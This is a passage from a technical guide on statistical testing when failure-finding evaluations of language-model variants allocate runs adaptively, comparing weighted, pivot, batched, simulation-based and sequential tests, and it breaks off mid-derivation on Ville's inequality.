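- Either the prediction converges to the true failure rate or the propensities settle down.

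A propensity floor that shrinks more slowly than $1/t$ is enough for the first three. The last condition matters because an inaccurate prediction $m$ brings the propensity back into the variance. After weighting, one run contributes an amount proportional to

$$p(1-p)+(1-g_t)(p-m)^2.$$

For a model that fails on 2% of runs, even predicting $m=0$ does little harm, since $(p-m)^2$ is 0.0004 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.0196. For a model that fails on 90% of runs, the same prediction adds as much as 0.81 to a variance of 0.09. The arm's observed failure rate so far is a better choice for $m$, as long as the evaluator keeps testing the arm.

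Equal variance in every run is not the only way to make the total predictable. Hadad and colleagues treat the total as a fixed budget and let the analyst choose what fraction $\lambda_t$ of the remaining budget to spend on run $t$. Spending $\lambda_t=1/(n-t+1)$ gives the square-root weights. Their "two-point" scheme instead uses

$$\lambda_t=g_t\,\frac{1}{n-t+1}+(1-g_t)\,\frac{t^{-\alpha}}{t^{-\alpha}+\dfrac{n^{1-\alpha}-t^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}},$$

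where $t^{-\alpha}$ is the rate at which the propensity floor shrinks. Under Thompson sampling, $g_t$ is roughly the current probability that the arm is the best one. If it is, its propensity will stay high and equal spending makes sense. If it is not, its propensity will shrink, so it is better to spend more of the budget early, while each run is still informative.

The three-arm simulations of Thompson sampling used arm means that were all equal, 0.1 apart or 0.5 apart, with uniform noise between −1 and 1. Both weighting schemes produced approximately normal statistics and intervals with roughly correct coverage, even for the worst arm in the 0.5 setting, which received only about 50 of 100,000 runs. The two-point scheme had smaller errors and narrower intervals than the square-root weights. The plain average often had a smaller error than either, but its ordinary intervals missed the true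 value far too often when the arm means were equal or close.

### Where the two-arm comparison falls short

To compare two arms, an analyst can weight each arm separately, subtract the two estimates and divide by the combined standard error. The standardized difference may not be normal, even though each weighted estimate is normal when standardized separately.

The limiting equations show why. Write $S_k=\int_0^1\sqrt{\psi_k(s)}\,ds$ for the average square root of arm $k$'s propensity. Van den Akker and colleagues show that arm $k$'s estimation error, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, approaches $\sigma B_k(1)/S_k$, where $B_A(1)$ and $B_B(1)$ are independent standard normal variables. At a gap of zero, the standardized difference is therefore

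$$w_A\,B_A(1)-w_B\,B_B(1),\qquad w_A=\frac{S_B}{\sqrt{S_A^2+S_B^2}},\quad w_B=\frac{S_A}{\sqrt{S_A^2+S_B^2}}.$$

The squares of $w_A$ and $w_B$ add up to one, so if the weights were fixed, the weighted combination would be a standard normal variable. But they depend on the ratio $S_A/S_B$, which varies by chance from one set of runs to another. Hadad and colleagues therefore require the ratio of the two arms' estimated variances to approach a fixed number. As with the run counts, many adaptive rules meet this condition only when one arm clearly fails more often.

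The resulting error appears to be small. In simulations by van den Akker and colleagues, the weighted statistic looked standard normal under both the invariant and classical forms of Thompson sampling, at both common levels they tried. It also stayed close to normal with four arms.

For the running example, the same large-sample calculation gives a final statistic of $dU+\sqrt{1-d^2}\,N$, so $d^2$ is the share of its variance that comes from the early difference $U$. With square-root weights, $d^2$ is 0.10 after an even split and 0.07 after a 99:1 split. Because $d^2$ changes so little, the false-positive rate is about 4.8%.

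### A pivot that is normal under any randomized rule

An analyst can remove the remaining error by weighting the difference between the arms run by run, instead of weighting each arm separately. Hadad and colleagues describe this option and prove that it gives a normal statistic. Van den Akker and colleagues combine it with a variance-stabilizing weight and call the result a *pivot*, a statistic whose null distribution is the same whatever the nuisance parameters are. They define it in continuous time. For 0/1 scores, one can write it as

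$$T_{\mathrm{piv}}=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t\left(\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_t=A\}}{g_{A,t}}-\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_t=B\}}{g_{B,t}}\right)(Y_t-\hat m_t),$$

$$h_t=\left(\frac1{g_{A,t}}+\frac1{g_{B,t}}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\hat m_t$ is a single prediction for both arms, based on earlier runs, and $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$. When the gap is zero, each term has mean zero given the past, because the expected score minus the prediction is the same for both arms and cancels.

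To find the variance of a term before weighting, suppose the prediction equals the common failure rate. The rule tests A with probability $g_{A,t}$, and the squared term then averages $\sigma^2/g_{A,t}^2$. It tests B with probability $g_{B,t}$, with an average of $\sigma^2/g_{B,t}^2$. The total is

$$g_{A,t}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{g_{A,t}^2}+g_{B,t}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{g_{B,t}^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac1{g_{A,t}}+\frac1{g_{B,t}}\right).$$

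Multiplying by $h_t^2$ leaves exactly $\sigma^2$ in every run. An inaccurate prediction would add $(p-\hat m_t)^2$ to $\sigma^2$, but the propensities would still cancel.

The two propensities can add up to less than one. If the evaluator also tests variant C, a run on C contributes zero to the sum, and C's failure rate affects only how often A and B get tested. The calculation holds for any values of $g_{A,t}$ and $g_{B,t}$, so C cannot change the null distribution in large samples. The sampling rule doesn't have to be translation invariant, but it must randomize, keep both propensities above some floor and record them, which rules out an ordinary UCB rule.

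The same weights determine how well the pivot detects a gap. If the true gap is $\delta$, the statistic averages about

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_t h_t.$$

With two arms, $h_t=\sqrt{g_{A,t}\,g_{B,t}}$, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.0995 for a 99:1 split. A run under the 99:1 split therefore adds about a fifth as much to the expected statistic as a run under the even split. With more arms, allocating runs to arms other than A and B also lowers $h_t$. If 90% of the runs go to C and 5% each to A and B, $h_t$ is 0.16.

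### Standardizing within each batch

Many evaluators run tests in parallel batches and update the propensities only between batches. The batched estimator of Zhang and colleagues uses this structure. For batch $b$, let $n_{A,b}$ and $n_{B,b}$ be the numbers of runs on the two arms and compute

$$z_b=\frac{\hat p_{A,b}-\hat p_{B,b}}{\hat\sigma_b\sqrt{\dfrac1{n_{A,b}}+\dfrac1{n_{B,b}}}},$$

using only scores from that batch. With $M$ batches of equal size, the test statistic is

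$$T_{\mathrm{batch}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{b=1}^{M}z_b.$$

The propensities for a batch are known when it begins, and the evaluator holds them constant until it ends. Given the past, the batch is an ordinary randomized experiment, so $z_b$ is approximately standard normal when the gap is zero, whether the propensities are 50:50 or 90:10. Earlier results help determine how many runs each arm gets in the batch, but they don't affect the distribution of the standardized difference. The $z_b$ are therefore approximately independent, and their sum divided by $\sqrt M$ is also approximately standard normal.

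The proof keeps the number of batches fixed and lets each batch grow. The smallest propensity may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly than one over the batch size. Batches may differ in size as long as their sizes don't depend on the scores. The theorem also assumes equal noise on both arms. For 0/1 scores this is true when the gap is zero, but an interval around a non-zero gap should use each arm's own variance.

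For small batches, Zhang and colleagues estimate the variance separately in each batch and replace the normal cutoff with one from a sum of Student-t variables. They tested two arms with equal means and batches of 25 runs. Up to about 300 runs in total, the test with square-root weights produced too many false positives, and the batched test controlled them more reliably. From 500 runs on, the weighted test also had the correct false-positive rate.

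The batched test tolerates changes over time that would bias a pooled comparison. Suppose both variants fail on 20% of runs in a first batch of 500 and on 40% in a second, because the second batch uses harder prompts. If variant A receives half of the first batch and 90% of the second, its pooled failure rate is about 33%, while B's is 23%. A pooled t-test would put this gap at about three standard errors, even though the variants fail at the same rate in each batch. The batched test avoids this error because it compares the variants within each batch.

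In simulations where the means of both arms drifted together, the batched test kept the correct false-positive rate and sometimes had much more power than the alternatives. If the gap between the arms may change, Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate interval for each batch, or a test based on the sum of the $z_b^2$. That test had low power when the gap was constant, but did far better when the gap varied.

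With two arms and constant propensities within each batch, the pivot's terms from a batch of $n_b$ runs add up to approximately $\sqrt{n_b/n}\,z_b$. The pivot and the batched test statistic therefore agree in large samples if the batches are the same size; otherwise, the pivot gives larger batches more weight. Like the batched test, the pivot compares the arms at the same moment, so drift shared by the arms does not bias it.

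### The batched test in the running example

The running example has two batches, the 100 early runs and the 900 later ones. The statistic for the early batch is $U$. With $z_2$ for the later batch, the batched test uses

$$T_{\mathrm{batch}}=\frac{U+z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

$U$ determines whether the later split is even or 99:1, but $z_2$ is approximately standard normal in both cases, so the false-positive rate is 5% in large-sample theory.

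This is less convincing for a budget of 1,000 runs. After a 99:1 split, $z_2$ depends on about nine runs of the less-sampled variant. At a 30% failure rate, each additional failure among them moves $z_2$ by about 0.7, so a normal curve describes its distribution poorly.

How much this matters depends on the variance estimate. A rough calculation that treats $U$ as normal and $z_2$ as discrete gives a false-positive rate of about 5% if the analyst pools the scores of both variants to estimate $\hat\sigma_b$, as Zhang and colleagues do, and about 7% with the separate variances of the ordinary t-statistic. Separate variances greatly underestimate the standard error when nine runs produce no failures or only one.

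Even with pooling, the normal approximation is poor when failures are rare. At a common failure rate of 2%, two failures in a set of nine runs would put $z_2$ about four standard errors from zero. That happens in more than 1% of such sets, but a normal variable would almost never be that far from zero. An evaluator planning to use this test should set a floor that gives every arm enough expected failures in every batch.

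### Which test detects more

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. The table below compares the power of five tests in the running example for a gap of 10 percentage points. The calculation sets each test's cutoff to give a 5% false-positive rate. It treats all averages as normally distributed and uses the noise level of a 30% failure rate for both variants.

| Test | Share of variance from the early difference (even split) | Same share (99:1 split) | False positives at the usual cutoff | Power at a 10-point gap |
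|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 10% | 45% | 6.7% | 66% |
| Batched test | 50% | 50% | 5.0% | 55% |
| Square-root weights | 10% | 7% | 4.8% | 54% |
| Pivot | 10% | 10% | 5.0% | 52% |
| Augmented IPW | 10% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 47% |

The pivot and the batched test have the correct false-positive rate because the early difference has the same influence after either split. The t-test needs a cutoff of about 2.09 but has the most power, since it gives full weight to every score on the neglected variant. The other tests in effect give a fixed weight to later runs, which provide little information about that variant. All five have much less power than a t-test with a planned 500/500 split, which would detect this gap 93% of the time.

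In van den Akker and colleagues' two-arm simulations under invariant Thompson sampling, UCB and softmax, the t-test with simulated cutoffs had more power than IPW, the weighted test and the pivot. The pivot had slightly less power than the weighted test. IPW had less power than the weighted test for small gaps, but generally more than both the weighted test and the pivot for moderate and large gaps. These simulations differ from the running example, where a single early decision can keep one variant at a propensity of 0.01 for 900 runs.

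The t-test is not the best possible test either. For normal noise, van den Akker and colleagues derive an upper limit on the power of any test whose result does not change when all outcomes shift together. The test that reaches this limit for a scaled gap $\delta$ uses

$$\delta\sqrt{I}\;T-\tfrac12\delta^2I,\qquad I=\left(\frac1{D_A}+\frac1{D_B}\right)^{-1},$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the final run shares and $T$ is the t-statistic with a noise variance of one. If $I$ is the same in every evaluation, this amounts to the t-test. If $I$ varies, the final split contains evidence about the gap that the t-test ignores.

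In these simulations, power was generally highest under Thompson sampling, which explored the most, and lowest under softmax. Large-sample figures overstate the power of the weighted test and the pivot. For larger gaps, their power still differed noticeably from its large-sample limit at 500 runs, while the t-test was close to its limit after 100.

With four arms, the t-test keeps its power advantage over the pivot only if the analyst knows how the other two arms perform. When Van den Akker and colleagues computed the t-test's cutoff from the true means of those arms, the test had more power than the pivot under all three rules. The pivot does not require these means, which a real evaluator would not know, so they recommend it for more than two arms and for sampling rules that are not translation invariant.

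Whether the batched or weighted tests have more power depends on the type of outcome. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, where the means did not drift, the weighted test always had slightly more power. *Assumption-lean weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments* (Niu and Ren, 2026) compared nine tests on two stages of 500 runs each, with Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy setting the second-stage propensities. The batched test could have more power than the weighted ones for 0/1 outcomes with success rates near 50%, but the weighted tests did better for continuous outcomes.

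The result for 0/1 outcomes reversed when events were rare. Niu and Ren built artificial experiments from a blood-pressure trial in which fewer than 10% of patients had a major cardiovascular event. In these experiments, the batched test had less power than the weighted tests, though it still controlled false positives. A test that used only half the data produced too many false positives because there were too few events for the normal approximation to be accurate.

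This is probably because their weighted tests use raw outcomes without subtracting a prediction. For 0/1 scores at a gap of zero, this makes the variance of the IPW difference proportional to $p$ instead of $p(1-p)$. The variance doubles at a 50% rate but rises by at most about 11% at rates below 10%. The simulated continuous outcomes all had a mean of zero when the arms were equal, so subtracting a prediction would not have reduced the variance. If this explanation is right, an evaluator can avoid most of the loss at high failure rates by using the augmented form.

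### Two-stage limits and more general targets

Niu and Ren also derive the large-sample distributions of these weighted statistics for two-stage experiments. Each limit is a weighted sum of two normal variables, one per stage. The weights and the correlation in the second stage may depend on the result of the first. The sum is generally not normal when the gap is zero or small, but its distribution changes smoothly into a normal one as the gap grows. They therefore simulate the cutoffs for both IPW and square-root weights. Their proof requires only a few bounded moments, so the outcomes need not follow a particular distribution.

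For square-root weights, their theory allows the propensity floor $\gamma$ to shrink as the budget grows, as long as $n\gamma$ still goes to infinity. The error of the large-sample approximation is of order

$$\sqrt{\gamma}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

A very low floor leaves too few runs on one arm, which makes the second part of the bound large. The two parts balance at $\gamma\approx1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.03 for 1,000 runs. The constants are unknown, so this value is only a rough guide, but it is three times the floor in the running example.

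*Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands* (Leiner, Bibaut and colleagues, 2026) extends variance stabilization to quantities other than averages and gaps. An *M-estimand* is a quantity that minimizes an average loss, such as a regression coefficient. An evaluator could use the method to estimate how the failure rate changes with prompt length, even if the regression model is only an approximation. For such quantities, the variance of a run's contribution depends on more than its propensity, so the analyst has to estimate that variance. Leiner and colleagues estimate it by reweighting the contributions of earlier runs, without splitting the data or training another model.

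They also prove a central limit theorem for evaluations in which the variance converges to a level determined by chance, as in the explore-then-commit experiment with a very short early phase. In these cases, dividing the estimate by its standard error is enough to restore a normal distribution, and the analyst doesn't need variance-stabilizing weights.

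## Critical values from re-running the sampling rule in simulation

The weighted and batched tests change the statistic so that the usual cutoff of 1.96 works. An evaluator can instead keep the ordinary t-statistic and change the cutoff. The evaluator simulates the whole evaluation many times, with the same sampling rule and two variants that fail equally often, and finds the value that the statistic exceeds in 5% of the simulations. The simulations take little compute because none of them calls a model. This method also works for rules that never randomize, such as UCB, but the evaluator must know the sampling rule well enough to run it again.

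### The procedure for two variants

1. Choose a common failure rate $p$ for both variants.
2. Start from an empty record and let the sampling rule pick a variant. Draw a score that is 1 with probability $p$, pass it to the rule, and continue until the budget runs out.
3. Compute the t-statistic $T$ from the simulated scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The cutoff $c(p)$ is the value that $|T|$ exceeds in 5% of the repetitions.
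5. Do the same for a grid of values of $p$, and declare a gap only if the observed $|T|$ exceeds the largest $c(p)$.

The last step is needed because the evaluator does not know the common failure rate. In large samples, the running example needs a cutoff of about 2.09 at any common rate, but with real 0/1 scores its rule behaves differently when failures are rare. At a 30% failure rate, about a third of early phases end with $|U|>1$ and trigger the 99:1 split. At a 2% rate, 52% do, because a single failure in one variant and none in the other gives $|U|=1.01$. In another 13%, neither variant fails and $U$ is undefined, so the simulation must handle those cases as the real software does.

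With 99 values of $p$ and 10,000 repetitions each, the search requires about a billion simulated scores. Too few repetitions make the cutoff noisy. With 500 repetitions, the false-positive rate at the estimated cutoff is typically off by about one percentage point, and with 10,000 it is off by about 0.2 percentage points.

The evaluator can use the data to narrow the search over common failure rates. If the gap is zero and the budget is fixed, the total number of failures follows a binomial distribution whatever the sampling rule did. After 300 failures in 1,000 runs, a 99.9% interval for the common rate is roughly 25% to 35%. The evaluator can search only that range and test at 4.9%, which keeps the total error at or below 5%. With two arms, Van den Akker and colleagues need no search if the rule is translation invariant and the noise does not depend on the failure rate.

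### Shuffling the scores

For a test of zero gap, the evaluator can also remove the common failure rate altogether. If both variants fail at rate $p$, a history with $s$ failures in $n$ runs has probability

$$p^s(1-p)^{n-s}\prod_{t=1}^{n} g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is now the propensity of the arm that the rule actually chose in run $t$. The probability of getting $s$ failures in total is $\binom ns p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$. Dividing one by the other gives

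$$P(\text{history}\mid s)=\binom ns^{-1}\prod_{t=1}^{n} g_t,$$

which does not contain $p$. In practice, the evaluator can shuffle the observed scores into a random order, feed them to the sampling rule one at a time and let it choose the arms afresh. The p-value is

$$\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with }|T|\text{ at least as large as observed}}{1+\text{number of shuffles}}.$$

A test that rejects when this p-value is at most 0.05 has a false-positive rate of at most 5% at any budget and with any number of shuffles.

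L. J. Wei and colleagues introduced exact methods of this kind in 1990, for trials of at most 20 participants using the randomized play-the-winner rule, under which a success makes the same treatment more likely for the next patient. In *Exact statistical analysis for response-adaptive clinical trials* (2024), Baas, Jacko and Villar add up the probabilities of all possible histories instead of sampling them, which an ordinary computer can do for about 1,000 participants. They applied both the search over $p$ and the conditional test to a rule that plans ahead to maximize successes but caps propensities at 0.9. The search gave cutoffs of 2.095, 2.103 and 2.100 for 60, 240 and 960 participants, so a larger trial did not bring the cutoff closer to 1.96. The conditional test had more power almost everywhere.

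Other rules need a much larger correction. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule for which the ordinary test had a false-positive rate of up to 82.2% with 50 participants. That rule aims to allocate participants in proportion to the standard deviation of each treatment's outcomes, and an evaluator who sends more runs to high-variance arms uses a similar rule. Exact tests are nevertheless uncommon. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found exact or conditional tests in only three of 36 health research studies.

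### A confidence set for the gap

*Inverting* the test gives a confidence set. For each candidate gap $\delta$, the evaluator simulates evaluations in which the variants fail at rates $p+\delta$ and $p$, and uses the statistic

$$T_\delta=\frac{\hat p_A-\hat p_B-\delta}{\text{standard error}}.$$

The confidence set contains every $\delta$ that the test fails to reject for at least one value of $p$. Shuffling does not work here because, with a non-zero gap, the chance of a failure depends on which variant the rule picked. The evaluator therefore needs to simulate over a grid of $\delta$ and $p$ values. With 100 values of each and 10,000 repetitions per pair, that is 100 million simulated evaluations, so it is sensible to start with a coarse grid.

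### When an estimated rate is good enough

One can skip the search and simulate only at the estimated common rate, as Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026) do in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*. They pool all the scores, estimate a single outcome distribution for all arms and simulate the cutoff from it. In one of their examples, with two arms that both have a mean of 0.7, a one-sided t-test gave 10.8% false positives with the usual 1.64 cutoff and 4.9% with the simulated cutoff. For common means from 0.1 to 0.9, the false-positive rate with the simulated cutoff stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 5%.

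Pooling works in this case because a small error in the common rate hardly changes how the rule divides the runs. An error in the difference between two arms can change it a lot. Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether variant A's failure rate is 30%, so the simulation also needs an estimated rate for variant B. The rule splits the first 500 of 1,000 runs evenly and gives the other 500 to whichever variant has failed more often, and both variants have a true failure rate of 30%. If B ends up with 250 runs, its observed rate has a standard error of 2.9 points. When that estimate is one standard error too low, A gets the extra runs in 76% of simulated evaluations instead of 50%. A's simulated average then varies too little, which makes the cutoffs too narrow. A larger budget does not help, because it shrinks the estimation error and the early chance differences by the same factor.

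Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, measured the false-positive rate under a similar rule with 5,000 runs, splitting the first 1,000 evenly. With the plug-in estimate, the rate was up to 12 percentage points above its nominal level.

### Simulation with optimism

Their remedy is to simulate the other arms with rates that are deliberately too high:

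$$\tilde p_k=\hat p_k+\frac{\ln\ln n_k}{\sqrt{n_k}}.$$

In red-teaming, this means assuming that the competing arms fail more often than observed. The simulated rule then sends fewer runs to the arm of interest, so its average varies more and the cutoffs are wider. The amount added to a competing arm's observed failure rate shrinks as $n_k$ grows, but more slowly than the largest fluctuations of an average, which are of order $\sqrt{\ln\ln n_k/n_k}$. The inflated rate therefore stays above the true one once $n_k$ is large enough.

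Cho and colleagues prove that this controls false positives in large samples for the mean of a single arm under three kinds of rule:

- an even split between two arms for the first half of the budget, followed by only the leader
- run-by-run UCB with a bonus that grows with the budget
- rules that keep a fixed share of random exploration and otherwise settle quickly on a unique best arm

The first two results cover ties, and neither of their sampling rules allows inverse-propensity weighting over the whole budget. The third result excludes a tie for the best arm, so it does not cover Thompson sampling when the top two variants fail equally often.

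In simulations with three arms, 0/1 outcomes and 200 to 1,600 runs, the method's 90% intervals were up to 50% narrower than those of the next best method, with the largest reductions for the worst arm. Coverage was similar to that of two weighted methods, although it could only be estimated to within a few percentage points from 200 repetitions. Cho and colleagues also reanalysed an online experiment in which a batched Thompson rule divided 1,000 participants among different wordings of ballot measures. Their intervals were up to about 50% narrower than the published ones for the three least popular wordings and slightly wider for the most popular. Computing an interval took 39 seconds on a laptop, using 100 candidate values and 100 simulations per value.

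The added amount is substantial at the number of runs in a typical safety evaluation. After 500 runs it is 8.2 percentage points, which is four standard errors for an arm that fails on 30% of runs and 13 for one that fails on 2%. Multiplying the added amount by the arm's estimated standard deviation would still satisfy the theorem's condition and would work better for rare failures.

An evaluator should also not use the method unchanged to compare two variants. The paper's appendix suggests fixing B at its inflated rate and varying the gap, with A's average as the test statistic. Taken literally, this suggestion would give A the inflated rate too when testing for zero gap. If both variants had 500 runs and an observed rate of 30%, the simulated averages for A would centre on about 38%, and the test would reject a gap of zero even though the two variants had identical results. Shuffling or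 a search over the common rate is better for comparing two variants.

### Weighing failures found against power

Li and colleagues use simulated cutoffs to choose a sampling rule before the experiment begins. They first show that the correction reduces power only slightly. With 200 runs and success rates of 60% and 40%, their corrected t-test detected the difference 52% of the time under Thompson sampling, compared with 43% for an adaptive randomization test, which keeps the scores in their original order and re-draws only the arms. The figures were 49% and 44% under epsilon-greedy. Under UCB, the randomization test had a power of 5%, no higher than its false-positive rate. UCB always chooses the same arms given the same scores in the same order, so every re-draw reproduces the original data.

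They also prove that when both hypotheses fully specify the outcome distributions, the classical likelihood ratio test with a recalibrated cutoff is the most powerful test under any sampling rule, because the propensities cancel from the ratio. This result does not extend to the usual case, where the failure rates are unknown.

To compare sampling rules, the framework finds the number of runs $n$ that each needs for a chosen power and scores it by

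$$\frac Rn-w\ln n,$$

where $R$ is the total reward. In red-teaming, $R/n$ would be the share of runs that uncover a failure. The constant $w$ is the price of a longer experiment: one more run is worth its cost only if it raises the total reward by more than the current average plus $w$. Their main example has six versions of a message to students, exam scores between 0 and 1, a target power of 80% and $w=0.01$.

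| Sampling rule | Participants needed | Average exam score | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 906 | 0.8100 | 0.7419 |
| Thompson sampling | 4,186 | 0.8251 | 0.7417 |
| Thompson sampling with 30% random picks | 1,338 | 0.8185 | 0.7465 |

With the usual cutoff, Thompson sampling would have appeared to need only 2,767 participants, but its false positive rate would have been 7.2%. Of these three designs, the mixed rule scores highest at $w=0.01$, but pure Thompson sampling would score highest at $w=0.001$ and the even split at $w=0.1$. The recommendation therefore depends on the penalty $w$, which the evaluator has to set. It also depends on a guess about how much the arms differ, though in a separate test the loss from a wrong guess was small unless the guess was far off.

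### What the evaluator must be able to re-run

The log of an evaluation does not show which cutoff is right. Suppose variant A leads by 18 failures to 12 after the first 100 runs. The running example and the simpler rule that always favours the leader 99:1 then treat the later runs alike. The two logs could be identical, but the first rule needs a cutoff of 2.09 and the second 1.96. A final statistic of 2.0 is significant under one and not under the other. The difference lies in what each rule would have done after a smaller early lead. The evaluator therefore has to keep:

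- **The code of the rule**, including its starting distributions, its tie-breaking and any manual overrides.
- **The random draws**, or the seeds that produced them. The simulation uses fresh draws, but replaying the old ones with the recorded scores should reproduce every logged choice, which tests whether the saved code is the code that ran.
- **The batch boundaries and delays.** A rule that updates after 100 parallel runs is a different rule from one that updates after each. The method of Baas, Jacko and Villar covers batches and known delays.
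- **The stopping rule**, because the simulated evaluations have to stop under the same conditions as the real one.

The sampling rule must also depend only on things the simulation can generate. If an attack generator rewrites its prompts based on the target model's replies, the simulation must produce replies as well as scores, and the evaluator rarely has a credible model of the replies.

### Many arms

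With $K$ arms, searching over $G$ possible rates for each unknown takes $G^{K-1}$ times as many simulations as computing a single cutoff. Comparing two attacks from a library of 30 leaves 29 unknown rates: the one the two attacks share and those of the other 28. Even ten values for each would give $10^{29}$ combinations.

Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every arm has the same outcome distribution when the null hypothesis is true. This assumption suits a test of whether any of the 30 attacks differ, but not a comparison of two particular attacks when some of the others clearly work better.

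Optimistic rates are not a safe substitute, because a higher rate for a third arm can lower the cutoff. In the three-variant version of the running example, comparing A with B requires a cutoff of 2.09 if C almost never fails and 1.96 if C fails on 90% of runs. A simulation that overstated C's rate by enough would produce a cutoff that is too low. For comparing two arms out of many, the pivot is more practical if the rule randomized and recorded its propensities, although it may detect fewer real gaps.

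### A human red-teamer

When a person decides which variant to attack next, the analyst has no coded sampling rule to re-run. The analyst could simulate several plausible habits, such as staying with a variant after a success, and use the largest critical value, but that value is valid only for the habits simulated. The weighted tests can't be used either, because they need propensities and nobody recorded them.

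The team can avoid the problem by having software flip a coin to decide which variant receives each attack the person writes. The person sees the reply but not which variant gave it. If the two variants are equally likely to fail on every prompt, the scores are independent of the coin flips, however the person adapts. The evaluator can therefore keep the scores fixed, re-draw the flips many times and read the cutoff from the results. This randomization test fails for UCB but works here because the coin is random, even though the person is unpredictable. Blinding is essential because someone who knew that variant A was ahead could switch to harmless prompts and preserve the lead.

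## Stopping early and choosing prompts from a fixed pool

Evaluators can use early scores to decide whether to continue testing, as well as which arm to run next. This *adaptive stopping* can occur without adaptive allocation, and correcting for one does not necessarily correct for the other. For example, the pivot and the batched test allow adaptive allocation but assume that the evaluator set the budget in advance. Confidence sequences allow both kinds of adaptation, but their intervals are much wider.

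### Repeated looks at a valid test

Suppose an evaluator alternates between variants A and B, so the allocation does not depend on the scores. Both variants fail on 30% of runs. If she computes the t-statistic once, after 1,000 runs, the cutoff of 1.96 gives 5% false positives. If she instead computes it after every 100 runs and stops as soon as it passes 1.96, the rate is 19%. The table is based on a normal approximation for the averages and evenly spaced checks.

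| Number of looks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |

Ten independent tests would produce a false positive 40% of the time. The actual rate is lower because successive looks share most of their data, but it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. With an unlimited budget, the t-statistic of two identical variants is certain to pass 1.96 eventually. By comparison, the adaptive allocation in the running example raised the false-positive rate only to 6.7%.

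An evaluator who plans ten looks in advance can simulate them and use the resulting cutoff, which is about 2.56 here. This doesn't help if nobody planned the stopping. A team that sees a t-statistic of 1.8 at the end of its budget and then adds another 200 runs has taken an extra look that no earlier simulation included.

### Stopping when the estimate looks precise

Some evaluation procedures stop when an estimate seems precise enough, whether or not it shows a difference. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes this for language models that write software. The procedure starts with a minimum number of runs and continues until a 95% confidence interval is narrower than a target or the budget runs out. It uses ordinary intervals for a fixed number of runs, with a Wilson interval for pass/fail scores and a t or bootstrap interval for other measures. In the case study, the target was a width of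 one percentage point for the success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached it after 30 passes through the benchmark and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B after 67.

Stopping once the confidence interval reaches a target width is much less harmful than stopping at a significant result. Chow and Robbins proved in 1965 that, for independent runs, intervals of this kind approach their stated coverage as the target width shrinks. The effect on the estimate is more noticeable at the wide targets that small budgets allow. With a target width of 10 points, a Wilson interval is narrow enough after 35 runs if none of them fails, after 51 if one does, and after about 320 if the failure rate is 30%. A model that truly fails on 5% of runs has a 17% chance of having no failures in the first 35, in which case the evaluator reports a failure rate of zero. The interval, from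 0% to 9.9%, still contains the true rate. But because evaluations with few failures end sooner, the average observed rate is too low, and the covariance formula for the bias under adaptive allocation also applies here.

Ortin does not claim that the intervals keep their coverage under this stopping rule, and recommends reporting and assessing the intervals and the rule together. The comparison in the case study is safe either way, because the two models' success rates differed by 11 points and the interval for that difference was about 1.3 points wide.

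*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) introduces a method that runs the same safety prompt many times to find failures that one or three runs would miss. The main experiments used about 90 prompts and fixed numbers of runs per prompt (100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8), so they have no stopping problem. Broadwater observes that estimates settle after roughly 20 to 50 runs per prompt and suggests that evaluators could stop once this happens, but does not prove that doing so preserves any error guarantee.

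A running average stabilizes as runs accumulate, even if it is far from the true rate. After 50 runs, the next score can move it by at most two percentage points, but its standard error at a failure rate of 5% is about three points. If a prompt has produced no failures in 50 runs, its estimate has stayed at zero, yet a true rate of up to 5.8% is consistent with the data at the 95% level. An average over 90 prompts is far more precise if the runs are independent. Broadwater warns that shared server conditions may correlate the runs, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

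### E-processes and Ville's inequality

A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after each run, with a stated probability that every interval contains the true value. The evaluator can check the results as often as she likes and stop for any reason. Confidence sequences are usually built from *e-processes*, which measure evidence against a hypothesis. An e-process is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its average value when the evaluator stops is at most 1, whatever rule she uses to stop.

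Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, describe the e-process as the capital of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis. To test whether arm $k$ has failure rate $m$, she starts with a capital of 1 and, before each run on the arm, predicts a failure rate $\lambda$ from the earlier scores. Her capital $M_t(m)$ is then multiplied by

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\ \text{ if the run fails,}\qquad \frac{1-\lambda}{1-m}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

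If $m$ is the true rate, the average factor is $m\cdot\frac{\lambda}{m}+(1-m)\cdot\frac{1-\lambda}{1-m}=1$, so her capital does not grow on average, however she chooses $\lambda$. If $m$ is wrong and her predictions are good, her capital grows exponentially.

*Ville's inequality* limits how often a fair game can make her rich. Let $\tau$ be the first run at which the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, or run $n$ if that has not happened by then. Stopping is the same as betting nothing from then on, which multiplies the capital by 1, so the average capital at $\tau$ is still at most 1. The capital is never negative, and it is at least $1/\alpha$ in every evaluation that reached the line. Therefore

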